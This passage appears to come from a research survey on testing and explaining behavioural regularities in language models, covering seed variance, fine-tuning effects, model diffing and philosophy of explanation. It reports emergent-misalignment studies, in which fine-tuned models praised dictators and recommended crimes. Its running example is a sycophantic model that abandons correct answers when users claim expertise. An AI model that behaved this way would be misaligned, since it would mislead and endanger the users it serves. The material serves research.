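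The study estimated the parameters α and β from two framings and used them to predict decisions in the third. It did the same across kinds of case, training on two and testing on the third, and then changed the framing and the kind of case together. For the most capable models, the AUC was close to 1 in all these tests, and R², the share of variance explained, was about 0.6 to 0.8. For less capable models, the predictions lost much more accuracy than when each prompt had its own parameters.

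The estimated thresholds show part of what goes wrong in weaker models. A model that follows instructions exactly should switch from declining to acting when z equals τ. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this in all three framings. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds depended on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words. (Their answers were also harder to use. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 answers could be read automatically, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.)

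Observers don't always need many answers to estimate z. For the best models, one numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In that respect, self-reports from these models can be quite accurate. But each probability is a judgement about one patient or player, whereas questionnaire answers describe a general tendency.

The belief can also differ between two runs on the same case. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Predictions were also better when z came from answers that shared the same reasoning. To explain one answer by a belief, researchers should therefore estimate that belief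 from the same conversation, after the model has reasoned.

Smolin and Wilder found a regularity that holds across wordings and subjects, at least in strong models. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, without a user who argues back. They also limit their claim to prediction and leave open whether models really have beliefs. Unlike "the model defers to experts", the regularity connects a model's answers with one another, so an observer needs at least one other answer about a new case before applying it.

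### Repairing a regularity by adding conditions

When a regularity fails after some change, a researcher can often save it by adding a condition. Suppose the model in the invented example gives way 60% of the time after "I am a physicist" but only 15% of the time after "I teach physics". "It gives way when the user claims expertise" is then too broad. She could replace it with either of these:

The model defers to the user about 60% of the time when the user claims to do research in a field, and about 15% when the user claims to teach it.

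B    The model gives way about 60% of the time after "I am a
     physicist" and about 15% of the time after "I teach
     physics".
```

Both fit the results equally well, but only A implies anything about chemists. To test A, the researcher has to hold out wordings as well as prompts. She could work out the condition from what physicists and historians write, then check whether it predicts the model's replies to chemists and chemistry teachers. If it does, she has learned something about the model from the original failure. If it doesn't, she can add chemists as another exception, but the rule is turning into a list of the cases she has tried.

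The threshold τ in Smolin and Wilder's formula is a successful repair of this kind. The rule "the model acts when it thinks the event is likely" would be wrong about many of their prompts, because a 15% chance justifies acting in some and not in others. Adding τ corrects the rule for every threshold, including those in framings not used in the estimate. For a strong model, two parameters are enough for all 12 prompts that state a criterion. The version with separate parameters for each prompt uses 24, and the best predictions for weaker models need that extra detail. This version can still predict answers about new patients, but it has no parameters for a thirteenth prompt.

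The repairs by Kocielnik and colleagues are partly general conditions and partly exceptions. One general condition is to ask about a specific behaviour, which anyone can do for a new task. They also suggest that self-reports carry over between conversations only when the behaviour itself does. This condition is general too, because a researcher can measure how stable a behaviour is before looking at any self-report. But they had only four tasks to try it on, and neither condition explains why the correlation was strongly positive for one Claude model and strongly negative for another, so the second model remains an exception until someone finds a reason.

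In the cover letters, the role affected one set of three cultural dimensions, and the request for reasons affected another. The dimensions within each set have nothing obvious in common, so no general condition is available to explain the pattern. A statement that fits all the results has to list the dimensions one by one, and it gives no basis for predicting the result for a seventh.

The description-length formula of Holtzman and colleagues gives a rough idea of when an exception is worth adding to a rule. Suppose an exception takes 30 bits to write down and applies to 5 of 1,000 conversations. If the rule predicted a 60% chance of the model giving way, but the model always keeps its answer in those five, the exception saves 1.3 bits for each. That is about 7 bits in total, less than the 30 needed to write it down. With 100,000 similar conversations, it would save about 660 bits and be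 well worth including.

Every added condition also leaves less evidence for each part of the rule. Five yes-or-no conditions would divide the 400 conversations with a claim of expertise into 32 groups of about 12. If the true rate in a group is 60%, the observed rate will typically differ from it by about 14 percentage points. Some groups will then seem to need their own exceptions purely by chance.

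The researcher can avoid this shortage by running more conversations, until she has measured the rate for the physicist's exact prompt as precisely as she likes. That rate would give her the best possible prediction of what the model will do on that prompt. But because it applies to no other prompt, she would only have measured the case she set out to explain, and would have no general statement to explain it with.

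## Stability across training runs and modified models

The 60% in the invented example describes one set of weights, the numbers that a single training run produced. If the developer repeated the training, or released an update under the same name, the weights would differ, and the new model might give way to self-declared experts more or less frequently.

The researcher therefore has to decide which models her regularity covers. It could cover only this set of weights, any model produced by the same training recipe (the architecture, data and procedure), or AI assistants as a class. The narrowest claim is enough to predict the physicist's answer, because that answer came from one set of weights. If a broader claim is true, the researcher also learns something about where the behaviour comes from, but she has to test more than one model to establish that claim.

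For this purpose researchers use training variants, models that differ from one another in only one respect:

| What differs | If the regularity stays the same | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data | It probably belongs to the recipe | It belongs to particular sets of weights |
| Training stage | It was present before the later stage | The later stage created, removed or altered it |
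| Fine-tuning data | It comes from something the variants share, such as their earlier training | It depends on what the data contain |
| An edit to the weights | The edit left it alone | The edit had an effect on this behaviour, intended or not |

### Early evidence from repeated training

The best-known early study of random seeds used BERT, the model that predicted star ratings in *CEBaB*. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%.

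McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who had tested only one of the worst models might have reported that BERT, once fine-tuned on this task, ignores word order, which was true of that model but not of some of the others. But the runs were reasonably consistent in the other five of the test's six main categories, so one unstable regularity doesn't show that the rest are unstable too.

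Runs with almost the same accuracy also differed on individual answers. Of the 9,815 examples in the ordinary test, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. On average, two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels. When two models disagreed on an example, the training recipe doesn't explain why one of them gave its answer, because the same recipe also produced the model that answered differently.

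Researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applied the term to the field as a whole. A training recipe is underspecified if many different models fit its data and pass its usual tests equally well, so that which one the developer gets depends on chance. The 100 BERTs seem to fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who separated the models that used syntax from those that relied on shared words. The two groups lay in different basins, which are regions of possible weights with low training error, separated by weights with higher error.

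Some differences between runs are only noise from the test, because two models may be equally accurate over all possible questions and still score differently on a limited set of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates this effect from 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test was only 0.21. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Variances are the squares of these numbers, so real differences accounted for about 7% of the variance between runs of the smaller model and 86% for the larger one. Noise on that scale could not have produced the range from 0% to 66%, but it could easily account for the 1.2-point range on the ordinary test.

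### Seeds in generative language models

Models that write text are expensive to train from scratch, so fewer of them have been trained with different seeds than models like BERT, which label existing text. The largest collection of such runs comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 training runs to the existing Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training generally went through the same phases whatever the seed, apart from a few outlier runs.

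Models trained in similar ways don't always learn the same abilities. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines five versions of Pythia-410m, each trained from a different random seed, on the task of working out who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". One of the five had not learned the task by the end of training, so a general statement that Pythia-410m can complete such sentences correctly would be wrong about that version.

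Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared token probabilities instead of abilities. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities q are from another's probabilities p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

If two models agree exactly, D is 0. If one begins its reply with an apology 60% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and we treat all other openings as a single alternative, D is 1.08 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over many tokens and found that models from different seeds first became more alike, then less alike, then slowly more alike again. Larger models converged again faster, while smaller ones never did. The models converged more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content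 words. Two runs may therefore agree closely on grammar but differ on the words that carry an answer's content.

Comparing even a few training seeds can show which conclusions are safe. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports experiments in which models train on an artificial language of brackets before moving to ordinary text. The study compares three seeds for one model with 3 billion parameters. The brackets raised the average score on a range of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A researcher who used only one seed could have reported that the brackets help with grammar or that they harm it, depending on the seed.

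### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a chatbot to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two models to find out which stage a regularity comes from.

Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination. They then scored each resulting model on 32 cognitive biases. For anchoring, for example, one prompt asks the model what share of a budget to allocate, and another asks the same question after first asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The researchers tested whether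 models had more similar sets of scores when they shared their pretraining or when they shared their instruction data.

One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b its average distance from those in the other group, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The direction of two biases also varied with the pretrained model. Most versions of OLMo had negative bias scores and most versions of T5 had positive ones, whichever instruction data was used. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

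They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The comparison between groups supports this, but a silhouette score of 0.104 still means a great deal of overlap. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these factors.

Changing the seed affected individual biases more than the overall pattern. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A bias score from one fine-tuned model is therefore an uncertain predictor of the same bias in another, even if the two share pretraining and instruction data.

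### Comparing a model with its modified version

Itzhak and colleagues knew in advance which biases to measure. An update may also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a method for finding such changes. It is a form of model diffing, like the methods that Kempf and colleagues compared, but it looks for differences within groups of similar prompts:

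1. A program sorts the prompts into contexts, each containing prompts on a similar topic. Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
2. For each context, a language model reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how their content differs.
3. A second language model, the discriminator, reads the hypothesis and one answer to a held-out prompt, without knowing which model wrote it. It returns a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
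4. A statistical test compares the scores for the two models' answers, with a correction for the number of hypotheses. A hypothesis that passes counts as validated.
5. The discriminator applies the validated hypotheses to answers from other contexts.
6. A language model summarises the themes that recur in the validated hypotheses.

Both models answer the same prompts, so a difference in topic can't be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. The fifth step also measures how far a hypothesis extends beyond the context where the method found it. Pope and colleagues report one AUC within that context and another across the remaining contexts.

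They first tried the method on differences they created themselves. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with and without an instruction to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a Taoist or someone interested in acquiring wealth. They tested each of 36 personas four times. The prompts for each persona came from the 35 contexts about the other personas, so a model playing a Taoist answered prompts about gun rights or mathematics. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed validation, with an AUC of 0.94 within a context and 0.88 across contexts.

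A hypothesis can distinguish two models without identifying the persona, so a judge model decided whether each hypothesis described the right trait. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that did, and on average 65% of contexts did too. Two of the researchers checked 60 of the judge's decisions and agreed with them about as often as with each other, roughly 80% of the time. Hypotheses that identified the trait also distinguished the models better in other contexts, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.82 for the rest.

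Some personas were much harder to recover than others. Opposition to LGBTQ rights emerged from only 10% of contexts, probably because the model tended to avoid playing that part. Even when the model was explicitly instructed to be "willing to defer to experts", only half of the contexts revealed this trait.

These personas came from instructions in the prompt, and the weights were the same in both conditions. Pope and colleagues also compared three pairs of models with different weights:

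- **Reasoning distillation.** Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1.
- **Knowledge editing.** Llama 3 8B before and after ten edits with ROME, a method that changes the weights directly to replace a fact.
- **Unlearning.** Llama 2 7B and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from three collections: statements about personality and values, the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia (BOLD), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives averages over three runs of the method.

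| Change | Prompts | Validated hypotheses | AUC within context | AUC across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Personality | 108 of 135 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Editing | Personality | 41 of 135 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Editing | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Editing | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
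| Unlearning | Personality | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The distilled model stayed closer to the question and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. The edited model had the strangest side effects. One of its ten edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the place where Abel Seyler was living when he died. Afterwards the model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. A conventional test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change. The model that had forgotten Harry Potter left more sentences about other people and things incomplete, or completed them wrongly.

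These AUCs are much lower than those for the personas. An AUC of 0.57 means that, given one answer from each model, the discriminator ranks the pair correctly only 57% of the time, so the hypothesis is of little use for any one answer. The averages also include only the hypotheses that passed, so they leave out the weakest. Unlearning may still have changed the model's personality, even though no such difference passed validation, because with 400 answers per hypothesis, a single real difference among 135 hypotheses would have needed an AUC of about 0.6 to pass.

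Validated hypotheses may also contain mistakes. Many combine several differences in one long sentence, and the discriminator can identify the model from one difference even if the others are false. Pope and colleagues therefore treat the hypotheses as signs that a difference exists, not as explanations of its cause.

The three runs repeated the comparison without retraining the models, so the results cover only one distilled model, one edited model and one model after unlearning. To show that reasoning distillation generally makes models describe themselves as AIs, researchers would have to distil several models, with several seeds, and compare each with its original.

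### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject sometimes changes a model so much that its old general description no longer fits. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

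The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. "This model gives harmful answers" would be a poor prediction for either set of questions, though it accurately describes a change from the original model.

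The rate also depends on how misalignment is defined. Researchers usually have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the result depends on both cut-offs. It also reports how often models misbehaved before fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B already had a rate of about 70% on the deception tests, so a high rate afterwards would not by itself show that fine-tuning had changed anything.

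Fine-tuning on bad advice tends to cause more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to prompts on other subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Each model answered 168 prompts eight times. Data that aren't harmful can also cause misalignment. In *Position* (2026), 5.9% of the coherent answers from a model fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences were misaligned, as were 4.5% of those from a model fine-tuned on scatological preferences.

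The security-course comparison, which was crucial in the original work, gave a different result in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the code and collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. The model without fine-tuning gave none. Fine-tuning on flawed code therefore seems able to cause some misalignment in both the original work and this smaller model, but an innocent purpose seems to prevent it only in the original work.

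Much of the variation comes from the individual prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict it before fine-tuning. They recorded the internal numbers that the original model computed for each training prompt and averaged them. Then they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average:

distance = 1 − cos(test prompt, average training prompt)

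The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, more distant prompts received less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models, the correlation was −0.07. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of single answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the model layer that gave the best correlation.

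*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with the pretrained models behind the original assistants. If fine-tuning merely undid the assistant's safety training, the questions that drew harmful answers from the pretrained model should also draw them from the fine-tuned one. The average correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variance. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of each training step. No schedule left the model markedly better aligned on other subjects without also making it learn the narrow task less well.

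Superficial features of the training data can matter as much as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful medical advice and a set of odd aesthetic preferences as small computer programs with the same content, and they rewrote insecure code as advice. Misalignment rates were on average 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a model's apparent immunity to renewed misalignment depended on differences in the length of its training answers. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the immunity they had first observed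 disappeared.

Rao and colleagues also gave their models a standard set of openly harmful requests and found no strong change in the answers. A misaligned model might therefore volunteer dangerous advice to someone who is bored, but respond to a request for help with a crime much as before. Someone who described the change as "the model has turned evil" would expect both kinds of answer to get worse.

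### What to test again after an update

None of these studies tracked commercial chatbot updates, which usually combine several changes. But they do suggest what a researcher should repeat when her model changes.

First, she needs to estimate the rate again, using the same held-out prompts, judge and settings for both versions. She also needs a large sample. Suppose deference to experts falls from 60% to 50%. With 50 conversations per version, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, as large as the change. With 400 per version, it is 3.5 points, and a test at the 5% level would detect the change about four times in five.

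She also has to check under which conditions the regularity holds. Given the results of Li and colleagues, prompts that resemble the new training data are a sensible place to start, but a test confined to the ten edited facts would have missed the edited model's sudden focus on Albania. An open-ended search for differences can suggest hypotheses she would not have thought of. Blandfort and Pawar found that even training a model to describe its own behaviour can change that behaviour.

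As with a change of prompt template, the rate can stay the same while individual answers change. To find out how the new version responds to the physicist's prompt, she has to run that prompt again, with and without the claim.

The update can't make an explanation of the old answer false, since that answer came from the old weights. But if the company has withdrawn those weights, she can no longer test the explanation by deleting the claim of expertise from the physicist's message and seeing what the old model would have done.

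### What a shared regularity shows about its origin

Suppose the researcher finds the same deference in every version she tests. If it persists when she changes the seed and then the instruction data, neither the original starting weights nor the original data are necessary for it. Whatever produces the deference must be present in all the versions, but they usually share several features, and the experiment doesn't show which is responsible.

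The dispute about emergent misalignment illustrates the difficulty. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the internal numbers of Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. They represented the difference between a reckless and a cautious speaker, and they were similar for four unrelated subjects. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. This suggests that fine-tuning makes use of something that was already in the model. (Blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, and Nadaf tested only one model.)

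Li and colleagues doubt that all misaligned models share such a direction. They found very similar internal directions for misalignment in a model fine-tuned on medical advice and one fine-tuned on financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77. Between the medical-advice model and one fine-tuned on insecure code, the cosine was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, its answers became more harmful. The three published models in which Nadaf found a common direction were all trained on advice, so part of what they share may come from the format of their training data rather than from the model they started with.

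The same problem is greater for claims about AI assistants as a class. Blandfort and Pawar could often predict a model's rates from the average behaviour of other models. This similarity might come from common pretraining text, similar fine-tuning, or the questions themselves. Assistants may also learn directly from one another. Pope and colleagues suspect that the distilled Llama acquired its more cautious answers along with DeepSeek's reasoning. If ten assistants defer to experts for shared reasons like these, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

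To attribute deference to the pretraining text, a researcher would have to pretrain the same architecture on different texts and keep everything else the same. Itzhak and colleagues considered this for cognitive biases and ruled it out as too expensive.

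## Whether a regularity that predicts an answer also explains it

Suppose the deference to experts in the invented example passes every test described so far. The rates remain 60% and 10% on held-out prompts, the difference persists when the researcher adds the claim of expertise at random, and neither rewording nor retraining changes it much. She can then predict fairly well how the model will react when a physicist contradicts it. But if the physicist asks why the model changed its answer about boiling water, does "it gives way to people who claim expertise" explain the change, or only show that it was predictable?

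### Treating a network's weights as laws

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that covering-law explanation applies to neural networks as it does to other things scientists study. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. To explain why the network called one image "dense", they would list the numbers that encode the image, the weight of every connection in the network's 18 layers, and the rule that it picks the most probable category. The classification can be deduced from these, with the weights serving as Hempel's laws.

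Nobody could take in such a list, but Erasmus and colleagues think this doesn't affect whether it explains. If a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it also follows from those facts and a hundred more detailed laws that together imply the first. The longer argument is harder to understand, but it is still a deduction from laws.

We could deduce the reply to the physicist this way without mentioning deference to experts, and the same method would work equally well for a network with random weights and no interesting behaviour. So even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, their argument supports explaining an answer by the weights, not by a behavioural regularity.

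Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies that weights can serve as laws. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded statements that merely combine a finite number of particular facts. A description of a trained network is such a statement, because it lists the value of each weight. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the function these weights define covers every possible input, including those nobody will ever enter. Páez also holds that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings fit the training data equally well. This is a problem for someone who knows only the training data, but a researcher with the model's files can read the weights.

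Páez adds that a law connecting a class of inputs with an output would have to hold without exception, and that networks don't have such laws. The regularity about experts has many exceptions, so it could support at most a statistical explanation. Páez also remarks that philosophers now regard both of Hempel's models as of only historical interest, because of well-known counterexamples.

### Valid arguments that explain nothing

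The most famous counterexample concerns a flagpole. When the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres tall casts a shadow 10 metres long, since

shadow = height / tan(elevation) = 10 / 1 = 10

The height of a pole, the position of the sun and the laws of optics explain the length of the pole's shadow. But someone can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same laws and the sun's position. This deduction meets Hempel's conditions for an explanation as well as the first does, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is as tall as it is.

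The same reversal is possible with a language model. Suppose the model writes "As a physicist, you will know" only to users who have said that they are physicists. We can deduce from this regularity and the wording of a reply that the user claimed to be a physicist. But the reply doesn't explain the claim, because the claim came first.

A more tempting mistake is to explain one effect of a common cause by another. Suppose models that score above 80 on some test of deference defer to experts nine times in ten, and this model scored 85. The score makes the apology very probable but didn't influence it. Both come from the model's weights. Similarly, a falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows. In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, the best predictor of a model's rates was the average behaviour of other models, which played no part in producing its answers.

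Henry Kyburg's example of hexed salt shows that premises can also be irrelevant. A magician casts a spell on table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so this sample had to dissolve. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the spell did nothing. Likewise, the model could give way 60% of the time to self-declared experts who write in complete sentences, even if the complete sentences make no difference.

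Erasmus and colleagues reply that adding a statement about spells to a good explanation makes it worse but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. If someone claimed instead that only hexed salt dissolves, the explanation would fail because the claim is false. Neither case quite matches the original, in which the only law is that all hexed salt dissolves. That law is true but omits the one fact that matters, that unhexed salt dissolves too.

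### Explaining improbable answers

Hempel's requirement of a high probability raises a different problem, because it leaves improbable answers unexplained. In the invented example, the model gave way to 60 of the 600 users who merely disagreed. The probability of giving way was therefore 10%, which is too low for Hempel's account to explain any of those 60 answers. The probability of keeping the original answer, as the model did in the other 540 cases, was 90%, which may be high enough.

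Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that this difference in treatment was a mistake. On his view, we explain an improbable result of a chance process in the same way as a probable one, by identifying the process and the probabilities of its results. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads nine times in ten understands a toss that lands tails just as well as one that lands heads.

Wesley Salmon built a general account on a similar idea. For him, a statistical explanation is a collection of the factors that make a difference to the probability of an event, together with its probability under each combination of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the condition for X to explain Y in this sense as

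P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y)

The claim of expertise belongs in the explanation of why the model gave way, because it changes the probability of giving way from 0.3 to 0.6, even though 0.6 is far from 1. It also belongs in the explanation when the model kept its answer, although it lowered the probability of keeping it from 0.7 to 0.4. Many people find this hard to accept, since "it stood firm because he was a physicist" sounds plainly wrong.

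Salmon's account can deal with hexed salt. Salt dissolves with the same probability whether or not a magician has cast a spell on it, so the spell is irrelevant once the explanation includes the fact that the sample is salt. The account can also deal with the confounded version of the expertise example, in which only the difficulty of the question matters, because the claim makes no further difference once difficulty is included. But a researcher who never measured difficulty would still count the claim as relevant. The flagpole also remains a problem, because height and shadow each change the probability of the other. Salmon later adopted an account in which explanations trace causal processes.

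Jeffrey's argument assumes that nothing beyond the probabilities decides the result. This is strictly false of a language model that runs on ordinary software, because the seed and the other details of the run determine every token, even one with a probability of one in a thousand. But the seed has nothing to do with physics or expertise, and a different seed might have led to the opposite reply. For a user who wants to understand the model, it is usually sensible to end the explanation at the probability.

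### Cummins on laws and effects

Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, makes a more basic objection. In his view no law explains the events it covers, because laws describe what happens without showing why or how. He mentions Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits:

wavelength = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3 this gives about 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The line's position confirms the formula, but nobody thinks the formula explains why the line is there. Defenders of covering-law explanation have tried to find a criterion that separates such formulas from explanatory laws. Cummins suspects they have failed because there is no difference.

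Cummins points out that psychologists usually call their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaker's mouth hear the consonant that the mouth appears to form. Citing the McGurk effect to explain why one listener misheard a consonant would only describe the same thing in more general terms. Cummins compares this to Molière's doctors, who say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. On his view, deference to experts itself needs to be explained.

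Cummins also separates explanation from prediction, which Hempel and Oppenheim had treated as two uses of the same argument. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and they still use tables because his explanation didn't improve the predictions. Physicists understand quite well why a falling leaf swirls, but they can't predict its path. A researcher with a table of a model's rates for every kind of objection could use it to predict the model's answers, but the table wouldn't explain them.

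"It caved because it is sycophantic" is an empty explanation. "Sycophantic" adds only that the model sometimes gives way, and the word would apply equally well if the model gave way to everybody or only to people who insist three times.

A disposition has more content when its conditions are stated. Cummins himself treats dispositions as conditionals, so salt is soluble if, other things being equal, it would dissolve when someone put it in water. Similarly, the model gives way about 60% of the time when a user claims expertise and about 10% of the time otherwise. This difference rules out both a tendency to give way whenever anyone objects and a fault that changes answers at random, since either would make the two rates equal. Even the dormitive virtue has some content, because it implies that the opium put the patient to sleep, rather than something else such as tiredness.

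None of this shows how the model comes to have the disposition. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, which builds on earlier work by Cummins, describes much of psychological explanation as a search for the bases of dispositions. Cummins's method, functional analysis, breaks a complex capacity into simpler ones that together produce it, much as an assembly line builds a car through a series of simple tasks. An analysis of the model's deference might break it into recognising a claim of expertise, checking whether the expertise fits the question, and lowering the score of the disputed answer. These steps need not correspond to separate components of the network, so the analysis is less detailed than a full account of the mechanism, but it explains more than a figure for how often the model defers.

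### The case for mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation belongs to this field only if it meets four requirements:

- It is about the model itself, meaning the network that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The software that draws a token, or that lets the model use tools, belongs to the larger system.
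- It refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- It follows the causal process from input to output without gaps.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

They list explanation by general laws as a separate kind from explanation by statistical relevance or by purpose. They don't consider the other kinds useless, but they have two main reasons for asking for more.

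Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which performs well on new inputs must have picked up some of the structure in its training data. They infer that its internal computation already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. Someone who looks only at inputs and outputs has to treat the network like an oracle, and the only reason to trust its predictions is that earlier ones came true.

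Their other reason is that two systems can give the same outputs by different steps. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Cummins compares a machine that multiplies by the method children learn at school with one that multiplies by repeated addition. Both give the right product, but the second takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N. Someone who thought the second machine used the school method would predict every product correctly but be wrong about how the machine computed it.

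Likewise, a language model could apologise whether or not it still represents the correct answer internally, and the same rate of 60% is compatible with both. The two cases could lead to different answers later in the conversation. For example, if the user then asks how long to boil potatoes on a mountain, the model is more likely to carry the error into its reply if it no longer represents the correct answer.

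*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, describes a mistake made by CLIP, an OpenAI image model that learned to match pictures with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that mattered did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand. Kästner and Crook add that ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect the mistake. They also acknowledge that this kind of research takes much more time and labour than methods that explain one output at a time.

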